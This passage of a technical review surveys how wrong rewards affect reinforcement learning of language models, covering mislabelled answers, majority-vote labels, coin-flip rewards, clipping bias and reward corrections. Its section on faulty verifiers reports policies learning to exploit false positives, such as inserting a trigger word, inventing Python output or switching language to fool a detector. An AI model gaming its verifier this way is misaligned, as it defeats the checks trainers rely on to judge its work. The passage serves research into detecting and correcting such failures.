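Zhu and Kang tested five algorithms with half the labels wrong, and none made up for the errors. Dr. GRPO, DAPO and SAPO change the normalisation, sampling or clipping. TIS corrects for differences between the policy that samples responses and the one being trained. PGFC is designed to correct for noisy rewards, and they gave it the true noise rate. No method beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on all the benchmarks, and all of them scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct labels.

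PGFC's failure is unsurprising because it uses one set of error rates to correct all prompts in the same way. Only the updates from mislabelled prompts need reversing, and the noise rate alone can't identify those prompts.

Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a widely used dataset for translating questions into database queries (Text2SQL), and found errors in 372 (62%). They corrected these by hand and trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on both the original and the corrected examples. On a test set that others had already corrected, the models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. PGFC gave no consistent improvement and made one model significantly worse.

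Two differences help reconcile these losses with Lv and colleagues' finding that training survived flipped rewards on 40% of questions. A flipped question rewards every wrong answer equally, whereas Zhu and Kang's labels rewarded one particular mistake that the policy already tended to make. Lv and colleagues also trained on each question at most once, while Zhu and Kang trained on each problem three times in mathematics and ten times in Text2SQL.

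The effect also depends on whether mistakes on different prompts push the shared parameters in the same direction. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), a pretrained model's errors are mostly specific to one prompt, so their gradients largely cancel across a batch, while the gradients towards sound reasoning add up. By this argument, wrong labels do the most harm when they reflect a misconception that recurs across many prompts, or when the policy sees the same prompts so often that their errors accumulate. The paper measures gradients on five models from two families, but its training runs use only Qwen3-4B-Base.

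### Labels by majority vote

Some methods use the group's most common answer as the label instead of a reference answer. *TTRL* (2025) introduced this approach for training on test problems without their answers, and raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 32.7% to 73.0%. When the most common answer is wrong, it is always an active label, because at least one response matches it.

On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, only 37% of the majority labels were correct at first, but 92% of the rewards were. *TTRL* calls this a "lucky hit". Even when the label is wrong, most wrong responses don't match it, so they correctly get no reward. Reward accuracy can therefore make the rewards look better than they are. Suppose that one of ten responses is correct, two share a wrong answer and the other seven give different wrong answers. The shared answer becomes the label, and 70%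 of the rewards are right. But the correct response gets no reward, so ρ− is 1, and two of the nine wrong responses are rewarded, so ρ+ is 2/9. J is then −0.22, and the update reinforces only wrong responses.

More sampling can't fix a majority that is wrong in the policy itself. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this error from the chance that a sampled majority differs from the policy's most likely answer. For a problem with two possible answers, they prove that the second error shrinks exponentially with the number of responses, at least as fast as

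e^(−2m(p − ½)²)

where m is the number of responses and p the probability of the correct answer. The binomial distribution gives the exact chance of a wrong label:

| Responses | Policy right 60% of the time | Policy right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 15 | 21% | 79% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% |

Sampling more responses makes the majority label more likely to be right on the first problem and more likely to be wrong on the second. The majority is often wrong on hard problems. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, it was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems.

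The sampling error also makes individual updates erratic. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) placed the same response in 100 different groups of 16. A correct response never got a negative advantage with a true reference, but with majority labels the update reinforced it in some groups and suppressed it in others, depending on the other 15 responses.

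Training then reinforces whichever answer is most common. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) proves that if the majority answer stays the same, its probability converges to 1, whether it is right or wrong. Trained on around 17,000 problems, Qwen3-1.7B-Base at first improved about as fast with majority labels as with true ones. Later, the majority reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps.

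Over 600 steps, training remained stable on datasets of 128 problems or fewer and degraded on datasets of 512 or more. In another run, the majority answer was wrong from the start on nearly all of 32 problems, and accuracy on other benchmarks still improved. One explanation is that a wrong label stops affecting the gradient once all the responses to a problem agree, because their advantages are then zero. A set of 32 problems soon reaches that point, while a large dataset keeps supplying new wrong majorities. This qualifies the prediction in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that returning to the same prompts lets their errors accumulate, since the policy saw each of the 32 problems 600 times.

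Training on majority labels can nevertheless work at least as well as training on a badly mislabelled dataset. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, majority votes gave an average of 36.9 in mathematics and 57.7 in the other subjects, compared with 35.5 and 49.1 for an answer key with 50% active errors.

### False positives that the policy can learn to trigger

A wrong reference answer directly affects only one prompt, but a verifier that accepts any response with a certain property creates the same shortcut on every prompt. Its errors therefore push the policy in the same direction. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies have learned to exploit such flaws in judge models and in the test harnesses that run their code.

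Egashira and colleagues studied the process in a setting where they could calculate every true reward. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with four responses to each of 64 new problems per step. Because no problem came up twice, the policy couldn't memorise individual errors. They then built specific faults into an otherwise perfect verifier:

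- random false positives or false negatives, at 20% or 50%;
- false negatives for correct answers that use, or fail to use, a common LaTeX marker for displayed formulas;
- false negatives for correct answers in English;
- false positives for answers within a certain percentage of the true value;
- false positives for any response that contains a chosen word or phrase;
- false positives for responses within a certain range of lengths.

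The table gives pass@1 on 500 new problems for the main settings.

| Verifier's error | Outcome | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ideal | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random false positives, 50% | Delay | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random false negatives, 50% | Delay | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers with the LaTeX marker | Delay | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% | Plateau | 69.2% | 54.3% |
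| Accepts "Certainly" | Plateau | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts "python" | Collapse | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Before training | | 20.6% | 16.2% |

In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly but approaches the same level. OLMo3-7B with random false negatives fits this definition only loosely, since it was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps. Systematic false negatives caused delays because the policy learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected correct answers in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Rejecting every correct answer on a whole subject would be worse, because the policy would have no accepted way to answer.

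In a plateau, accuracy rises and then levels off too early. With the verifier that accepted nearly correct answers, the false-positive rate approached 1 by about step 50. Almost every response then earned the reward, which left almost no reward differences within a group for the model to learn from. For OLMo, even pass@16 ended at 70.4%, below the untrained model's 75.8%.

In a collapse, the policy loses ability it already had. The policy used the word "Certainly" in front of solutions that could still be correct. But the word "python" led it to write Python-like code and then make up the output, so the reward reinforced a habit that made its answers wrong.

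Some gaps were hard to exploit. False positives that depended on length usually only delayed training, although those triggered by lengths around 300 tokens did more damage, probably because normal solutions were already about that long. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so false positives triggered by that word had no effect on it. The same model usually collapsed, however, when the verifier accepted nearly correct answers, perhaps because it could already produce those and further accuracy earned no extra reward.

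### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues propose a measure of whether a trigger goes with good or bad responses. Let S_t be the sampled responses that contain trigger t, and let A*(y) be the advantage that response y would get from a perfect verifier. The conditional advantage is the average over those responses:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) Σ A*(y), summed over the responses y in S_t

In the earlier group of eight with three correct responses, the clean GRPO advantages are +1.291 for correct responses and −0.775 for wrong ones. If four of the eight responses contain the trigger, C(t) is +0.26 when two of those four are correct and −0.26 when only one is.

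Egashira and colleagues measured this for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's responses before training. They trained one policy for each of 51 phrases, with a verifier that rewarded any response containing the phrase. Four of the results show the pattern:

| Phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
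| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases associated with correct solutions led to a plateau whether they were common or rare. Among phrases associated with wrong solutions, common ones led to collapse and rare ones usually did little. In the collapsed run, the policy repeated the prompt instead of answering.

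Group-based training helps explain why a trigger's frequency matters. A response with the trigger always gets a reward of 1, so its Dr. GRPO advantage is 1 minus the group's mean reward. This advantage is never negative, even if the response is nonsense. But a trigger that occurs in 5.9% of responses appears in only 22% of groups of four, compared with 42% for one that occurs in 12.8%. Meanwhile, the policy is learning to solve the problems properly, which raises the mean reward and shrinks the trigger's advantage. A rare trigger's advantage can therefore shrink before the trigger is reinforced enough to spread. The trigger probably becomes less frequent because of shared parameters, as updates towards correct solutions also make the patterns around the phrase less likely.

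A similar calculation helps explain the results when the faulty verifier rewarded "python" only some of the time. Suppose responses containing the trigger are rarely correct, and the verifier rewards half of the wrong ones. Their average reward is then about 0.5. Once the policy solves more than half of the problems without the trigger, responses containing it score below average, and training removes it. Consistent with this, Egashira and colleagues saw only a slight delay at 50%. At 80%, the Qwen run began to collapse but started recovering after about 100 steps.

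Conditional advantage describes the trigger before training, but it requires true rewards for a sample of responses and someone who already suspects the trigger. With a real verifier, the difficult part may be thinking of the right property to test.

### A lower error rate with a worse result

Egashira and colleagues showed in one comparison that a verifier's initial error rate can be misleading. They took the verifier that accepted answers close to the true value and halved the accepted range, keeping only the part above the true value or only the part below. The new verifier made strictly fewer errors on any given set of responses, but training with it gave worse final results, especially for OLMo.

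Suppose the true answer is 100 and a policy's answers usually land a few units above or below the number it aims for. If the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, the policy does well by aiming for 100. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, aiming for 100 fails about half the time, and aiming for 105 nearly always succeeds. The narrower range therefore rewards a consistent overestimate, even though it accepts fewer wrong answers.

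Occasional access to the true verifier helped more with plateaus than with collapse. Using it on one step in ten let the runs that had plateaued improve after a delay. The "python" run still collapsed at that rate, and needed the true verifier on every second step to avoid collapse. In most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then gave every response the same reward and contributed no gradient, so any further learning came from the true verifier.

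### Signs in a training run

The clearest warning is an observed reward that rises while accuracy on a trusted check stalls or falls. In one majority-vote run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the training reward kept increasing over roughly 260 steps, but the share of rewards that were correct dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48. The check works only if it doesn't share the reward's errors. For example, a more careful comparison with the same wrong reference answers would miss the problem.

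A rising false-positive rate is a second sign. It can climb within 50 steps, so measuring it only at the beginning and end of a run may be too late. The rate can also rise without any exploitation, because training removes the wrong responses that the verifier rejects and leaves the ones it accepts. Suppose 80% of responses are wrong at first and the verifier accepts a tenth of them. If only 16% are wrong later and it accepts half, the false-positive rate has risen from 0.1 to 0.5, but false positives make up 8% of all responses both times. Growth in this overall share is stronger evidence that the policy has found a trigger. If the share grows, the wrongly rewarded responses are worth reading for a common phrase, format or type of answer.

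Shorter responses are a weaker sign. In the experiments by Zhu and Kang, training on wrong labels produced responses 5.2% to 23.9% shorter than training on correct ones. On AIME, the average fell from 1,343 tokens to 932 when all labels were wrong. But in *TTRL*, responses to MATH-500 problems became 44% to 73% shorter while accuracy rose at every difficulty level. Some of the collapsing runs by Egashira and colleagues produced very long responses. A sudden change in length is a reason to check accuracy, but it is weak evidence without that check.

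With majority labels, one can also track how often each problem's label changes. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that labels change less often before the policy locks onto one answer. This gives some warning without reference answers, but labels also change less often when the policy settles on the correct answer.

Average accuracy can hide the damage that repeated errors do. Gupta and Joshi cite majority-vote runs on three models in which the policy became unable to solve 21.6% of problems and newly able to solve 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed level or rose. The policy had become more reliable on problems it could already solve. Tracking individual problems, or pass@k along with pass@1, would reveal the losses.

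### Structure and rate

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that "the structure of an error matters more than its rate". The arithmetic experiments strongly support this. Random false positives at a 50% rate lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points, while false positives for a single word lowered it by 85. Xin draws a compatible conclusion from the audit of mathematics checkers, whose formatting failures would not show up in an average error rate.

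The claim is most convincing for rates measured before training, because structure determines whether the policy can raise the rate. False-positive rates measured later would have been near 1 in both the plateaus and the collapses. J would then be close to zero, which correctly predicts that learning stops. Structure still matters once the rate is known, because J doesn't predict that accuracy falls almost to zero with "python" but stays above 50% with "Certainly".

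The error rate also matters among errors of the same kind. Zhu and Kang's losses grew with the share of wrong labels, and Egashira and colleagues prevented a collapse by making the same trigger work less often. In another study in the survey, judges with 81% accuracy or less left a policy worse than it started, and judges with 92% or more improved it.

Systematic false positives aren't always harmful either. One study that Gupta and Joshi describe trained on the original MBPP tests, which accept some wrong programs. Accepting these programs raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20 points. False positives did not become more common over 800 steps, so the policy had apparently not learned to exploit the tests.

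The evidence is also narrow. The distinction between random and systematic errors comes from one controlled study, in which the researchers chose the triggers and the task was simple arithmetic. Its main results held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model, a stronger check than most studies in this literature report. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and several central results rest on one seed or one pairing of policy and judge. For agents that carry out long tasks, Gupta and Joshi found audits of verifiers but no studies of how verifier errors affect training.

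## Checking whether a gain came from the reward at all

Suppose a trainer replaces the verifier with a coin flip, so that every response has the same chance of earning a reward. J is then zero, and without clipping the expected update is zero too. If accuracy consistently rises anyway, something other than the reward is raising it, and the same effect may be present in runs with partly wrong rewards. Researchers who don't measure this effect can mistake it for tolerance of noise.

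### Gains from coin flips and wrong labels

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on five kinds of reward, using 16 responses per prompt and no KL penalty. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. The table gives the gains after 300 steps.

| A response earns the reward if | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
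| it matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| it matches a wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| a coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| it has any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip produced nearly three quarters of the gain from true rewards. The wrong-label result is less surprising because Zhu and Kang later found that some of the supposedly wrong labels were correct. Shao and colleagues also suggest that many wrong labels were close to the true answer, and that a response must contain a readable answer to match any label.

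Rewarding responses at random, with probability 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.001, eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points. At 0.001, only 1.6% of groups of 16 contain any reward. With a probability of zero, no group produces an update, and accuracy didn't change.

Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse when rewards were assigned by coin flip, although true rewards did improve Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B. Even if most of Qwen's responses are correct, that doesn't explain why it gained from coin-flip rewards. Most of the rewarded responses would be correct, but so would most of the penalised ones, and the two effects cancel.

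### A habit the model already had

Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500 contained Python code. The model had no way to run the code, so it predicted the output. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. During training with coin-flip rewards, the share with code rose to 95.6%. If accuracy had stayed the same for both kinds of response, this shift would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to 59.5%, accounting for about half of the observed gain.

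Shao and colleagues tested the link between code and scores by making Qwen start every response with a sentence promising to use Python. This raised its score to 64.4% without any training, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. The reward for boxed answers stopped helping Qwen when responses containing code could no longer earn it. The wrong-label reward still helped on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so code can't be the only useful habit, and avoiding repetition was another.

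A shift towards code explains how accuracy could rise, but not why coin flips would favour the more common style.

### How clipping can favour the likelier option

Clipping is one possible reason. In these runs the trainer made eight updates for each batch of sampled responses, so clipping could take effect. If a policy gives a common option probability 0.85 and a rare one 0.15, then with ε = 0.2 the clipping limits are 0.68 and 1.02 for the common option, and 0.12 and 0.18 for the rare one.

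Suppose earlier updates have shifted the log-odds of the common option by 0.4, up or down with equal probability. The next advantages are +1 or −1, also with equal probability.

| Chance shift | Common option | Rare option | Clipping removes | Average push on the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.894 | 0.106 | penalties on the rare option | −0.047 |
| Down | 0.792 | 0.208 | rewards for the rare option | +0.082 |

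When the common option has become more likely, the rare one is below its lower clipping limit. Negative advantages no longer affect the rare option but positive ones still do, so the average update pushes it back up. When the common option has become less likely, the rare one is above its upper limit and the average update pushes it down. Without clipping, the average update would be zero in both cases.

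The push that restores the common option is 1.7 times as strong as the opposite push, because a given change in log-odds changes the probabilities more when they are closer to even. The common option therefore gains on average across the two cases. If both options start at 0.5, the pushes cancel.

Shao and colleagues illustrate the bias with a single token. If its probability is 0.85, its upper limit is 1.02, and since a probability can't exceed 1, clipping never pushes it down. The two-option calculation gives a weaker bias because raising the common option also pushes the rare one below its lower limit. In the table, the upper limit favours the common option, while the lower limit favours the rare one. This fits the analysis in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability.

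To test whether clipping bias explained the gain, Shao and colleagues removed clipping, either by deleting it from the loss or by making only one update per batch. Coin-flip rewards then produced no gain on average over several seeds. But the runs with one update per batch had one-eighth as many updates in total, and the runs with clipping deleted varied widely, with some reaching high accuracy. In February 2026, they nevertheless revised the abstract to give clipping bias as the explanation, where the original had left the mechanism open.

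### Is the clipping effect large enough?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the coin-flip experiment with the same model and main settings and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Results varied so much between runs that neither set of runs establishes whether clipping causes the gains.

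Chen and colleagues also calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they compare average sizes and ignore direction. With coin-flip rewards, the unclipped part mostly cancels across updates, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of updates, while a steady bias grows in proportion to that number. A bias one seventeenth as large would therefore match it after about 17², or 289, updates.

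Their explanation is that models benefit from coin-flip rewards when they are already strong on the training problems. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with coin-flip rewards and no clipping, before its gradients exploded at around step 150. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made no similar gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without improving when it was trained on the much harder AIME problems.

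The theory behind this explanation measures how much advantage the correct responses lose when a coin replaces the verifier. With n correct responses in a group of G, the average total loss under Dr. GRPO's advantages is

n(G − n) / G

For groups of 16, the loss is 4 with eight correct responses and 3 with either four or twelve, so the formula doesn't favour strong models over weak ones. The loss equals all the advantage that the correct responses would have had with true rewards, so their average advantage is zero. The formula may help explain why accuracy fluctuates less in a model that is right 75% of the time than in one that is right half the time, but it doesn't explain why either would improve.

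Sharpening concentrates more probability on a policy's most likely answers, which raises accuracy without any new information if those answers are usually correct. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) proves a version of this for training that reinforces every sampled response equally, provided the policy already leans towards better tokens than its reference model does. The theorem doesn't cover coin-flip rewards with a group baseline, because they reinforce some responses and penalize others.

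Sharpening also doesn't fit the unclipped runs by Chen and colleagues, where entropy rose while accuracy improved. Entropy fell in their clipped runs. They calculate that for a policy with two options, unclipped updates from coin-flip rewards raise entropy on average if the likelier option has a probability above 0.824, and lower it if the options are more even.

### Benchmarks in the training data

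A benchmark score can also rise because the model recalls the answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often the models reproduced the rest exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
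| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems. It could hardly have worked these out from the partial text, so its pretraining data almost certainly included many of them. Wu and colleagues combine this with the clipping explanation, since memorised answers already have high probability and clipping favours likely tokens. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis, that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

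To test without contamination, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of each kind. Accurate rewards steadily improved performance, while rewards assigned by coin flip made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly destroyed performance.

The new problems also differ from MATH-500 in having long decimal answers, though, and the accurate reward gave partial credit for close ones. Coin-flip rewards might fail there simply because the model has no underused habit that helps with such problems. In the original experiments by Shao and colleagues, coin-flip rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, which is newer than the models, the gains from all rewards except true ones ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. This fits memorisation, but each test has only 30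 questions.

### Starting scores that are too low

Some reported gains come partly from underestimating the starting model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*. In most of them, the reported starting scores were well below those in official releases or standardised evaluations. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the starting model under a proper evaluation. The differences came from ordinary choices such as the prompt, sampling temperature, output limit and answer extraction method.

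Data from Shao and colleagues support this criticism. Putting meaningless placeholder text in front of each problem raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 49.4% to 68.8%. Training with coin-flip rewards had raised it to 70.8%, only two points more than the placeholder text did, and training with true rewards to 78.5%. Better formatting explains little of the gain from placeholder text, since the share of responses with a readable answer rose only from 78.9% to 84.1%. Wu and colleagues similarly found that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model up to the score it already got without a chat template, the standard text that marks the turns of a conversation.

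Most of the 21.4-point gain therefore probably came from the model shifting to a better way of answering that it could already use. A low starting score leaves room for such a gain, whether clipping or chance causes the shift.

### The same test with other algorithms

In 2025, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used coin-flip rewards to check whether training algorithms follow the true policy gradient. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLOO, PPO, GRPO and REBEL, which fits differences in log-probability between two responses to the difference in their rewards. With RLOO and REBEL, accuracy stayed flat under coin flips and rose only with true rewards. With PPO and GRPO, accuracy changed considerably in either direction under coin flips. GRPO improved the policy with one seed and damaged it with another.

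In a bandit problem with two equally good choices and no language involved, GRPO shifted the policy toward whichever choice was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE showed no bias toward either. Memorised answers can't explain this result, so the algorithm itself can create a bias.

Oertell and colleagues attribute the changes to shortcuts such as clipping and normalisation. But when rewards are coin flips, dividing by the group's standard deviation still leaves each response with an average advantage of zero, so it can add random variation but not a consistent direction. Clipping is therefore the likelier source of the preference in the bandit. The language-model result is harder to interpret. A consistent bias towards one behaviour wouldn't raise accuracy with one seed and lower it with another, so random variation probably matters there too.

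### Coin flips as a probe of capability

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, turn the puzzle into a measuring method. If rewards carry no information about correctness, any average improvement must come from what the model and its prompts already contain. They prove that replacing the verifier with any other leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged, as long as the rewards are independent coin flips and no decision about stopping or selecting runs depends on correct answers. They measure

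average accuracy after coin-flip training − accuracy before

They applied this to checkpoints saved during OLMo-2-7B's original training, using newly generated grade-school problems and 500 steps of reinforcement learning. Early in pretraining, neither true rewards nor coin flips added more than half a point of accuracy on average. By the end of pretraining, accuracy started at 2.5%, and true rewards added 79.5 points while coin flips added 4.3. Shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more curated data, accuracy started at 13.5% and coin flips added 26.8 points.

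Gains on newly generated problems are evidence that contamination isn't the whole explanation. They also show that OLMo models can benefit from coin-flip rewards, though the effect varied erratically between checkpoints. Over twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues tested whether a stronger policy gains because it produces better responses. They trained two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training, on the same stored responses with the same coin flips. Each average covers 16 runs.

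| Source of the responses | Gain, end of pretraining | Gain, early mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| Early mid-training | +2.9 | +13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of responses, so the quality of the responses can't be the whole explanation.

The prompt also affects the gain. Mao and colleagues replaced every training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs still improved from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they also removed the instruction, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Training on nonsense questions can't have taught the model how to solve them, so it probably made the model better at using skills it already had. Mao and colleagues accept that the change may be superficial, such as producing answers more reliably.

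The 68.5% also comes from a run selected as the best, and selecting it requires the correct answers, which the coin flips were meant to exclude. Only the averages measure what coin-flip training achieves.

### Controls for a noise experiment

A study of noisy rewards can include a control run that rewards answers by coin flip, with the same model, prompts, algorithm and number of updates. The coin flip should reward answers about as often as the noisy verifier does, because Shao and colleagues found that the frequency of random rewards affects how quickly accuracy rises. In their experiment, accuracy rose 29.1 points with true rewards and 24.1 with wrong labels, so wrong labels seem to preserve 83% of the gain. But coin-flip rewards alone raised accuracy by 21.4 points. Subtracting that from both gains leaves 7.7 points for true rewards and 2.7 for wrong labels, or 35%. The subtraction is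 only a rough guide, since true rewards may encourage some of the same habits as random ones.

Some noise experiments already include this control. Rad and colleagues included a setting with J = 0, where right and wrong answers are equally likely to be rewarded, and accuracy hardly rose. Effects unrelated to the reward's information about correctness therefore explain little of the improvement in their other runs.

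A format-reward run shows how much the policy gains just from formatting its answers correctly. A coin-flip run is still needed, because in experiments by Shao and colleagues it gained 7.6 points more than the format-reward run. The untrained model also needs to be tested with several reasonable prompts and the recommended sampling settings. A gain that disappears when the untrained model gets a better prompt isn't evidence that the policy learned from the reward.

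The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using such baselines and testing several model families. Testing several families matters for research on verifier errors because nearly all the training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. Different sizes of Qwen aren't a good substitute for other model families, since they share much of their pretraining data.

At least one benchmark should be newer than the model, so that the model can't have trained on it. Zhu and Kang included AIME 2025 and AMC 2024 for this reason. But small tests give imprecise results. If a model solves 20% of problems, its score from one attempt at each of 30 questions has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Newly generated problems are also unseen and can be numerous enough for a precise estimate, provided they resemble the task of interest.

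The coin-flip experiment needs as many seeds as the noisy-reward experiment, and every result should be reported. For the OLMo-2 checkpoint that gained 26.8 points on average, four of the eight runs by Mao and colleagues ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The other four must have averaged between 8% and 17%, close to where they started. Someone who ran only one seed could easily have concluded that coin flips work very well or that they do nothing.

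## Correcting the gradient, the verifier or the labels

A trainer who knows that some rewards are wrong can adjust the rewards before the update, use a better verifier, or fix the reference answers and tests the verifier uses. Adjusting the rewards takes almost no extra work once someone has measured the error rates. But the adjustment doesn't show which rewards are wrong, so it can correct them only on average.

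### The backward correction

The correction that Natarajan and colleagues devised for classifiers carries over directly to 0/1 rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each observed reward r̃ with

r̂ = (r̃ − ρ+) / J

Researchers call this a backward correction because it works back from the observed reward to the true one. It is unbiased because random flips give an average observed reward of ρ+ + J r*:

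E[r̂ | r*] = (ρ+ + J r* − ρ+) / J = r*

With ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, a reward of 1 becomes 1.286 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.143. A correct response then gets an average reward of 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1, and a wrong one gets 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0.

The correction increases the reward's variance. The corrected reward has a variance of ρ−(1 − ρ−)/J² for a correct response and ρ+(1 − ρ+)/J² for a wrong one. The table gives the average of these two variances for the noise levels that El Mansouri and colleagues tested. For comparison, the true rewards have a variance of 0.25 when half the responses are correct.

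| ρ+ | ρ− | J | A reward of 1 becomes | A reward of 0 becomes | Variance from flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 1.19 | −0.06 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.29 | −0.14 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.60 | −0.40 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.33 | −1.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6.00 | −4.00 | 24.5 |

In the last row, the flips contribute 98 times as much variance as the real differences between responses. The ratio is also 98 without the correction, because dividing by J enlarges both by the same factor. The correction restores the size of the average update but adds no information about which responses are correct.

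### Why GRPO needs a different divisor

GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so shifting all the rewards or multiplying them by a positive number leaves its advantages unchanged. The backward correction does exactly these two things when J is positive, and GRPO's normalisation therefore cancels it completely. (When J is negative, the correction reverses the sign of every advantage.)

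El Mansouri and colleagues get around this by dividing by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. The variance of the corrected rewards in a group includes real differences and flips, so they subtract the part they expect from flips:

Z = Var(r̂) − [r̄ ρ−(1 − ρ−) + (1 − r̄) ρ+(1 − ρ+)] / J²

Here r̄ is the group's mean corrected reward, which estimates the success probability, and Var(r̂) is the sample variance, with G − 1 in the denominator. On average, Z equals the variance of the true rewards. The corrected advantage is (r̂ − r̄)/√Z.

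Take the earlier group of eight, in which responses 1, 2 and 3 are correct and the verifier also rewards response 4. With ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, the calculation runs as follows:

- the four rewarded responses get r̂ = 1.286, and the other four get −0.143;
- the mean r̄ is 0.571, so each response lies 0.714 above or below it;
- the sample variance is 8 × 0.714² / 7 = 0.583;
- the expected variance from flips is (0.571 × 0.16 + 0.429 × 0.09) / 0.49 = 0.265;
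- Z is 0.583 − 0.265 = 0.318, and its square root is 0.564.

The correction changes the GRPO advantages from +1 to +1.27 for the rewarded responses and from −1 to −1.27 for the others. Under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, they grow from ±0.5 to ±0.714. For the three correct responses, +1.27 is close to the +1.29 that accurate rewards would have given. Response 4 should have had −0.775, so raising its advantage from +1 to +1.27 makes its error larger.

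In unbalanced groups the estimate is fragile. The next table uses the same error rates and gives the advantages of rewarded and unrewarded responses.

| Rewarded, of 8 | Z | Ordinary GRPO | With √Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.066 | +2.65, −0.38 | +4.85, −0.69 |
| 2 | 0.223 | +1.73, −0.58 | +2.27, −0.76 |
| 4 | 0.318 | +1.00, −1.00 | +1.27, −1.27 |
| 6 | 0.121 | +0.58, −1.73 | +1.03, −3.08 |
| 7 | −0.087 | +0.38, −2.65 | depends on the floor |

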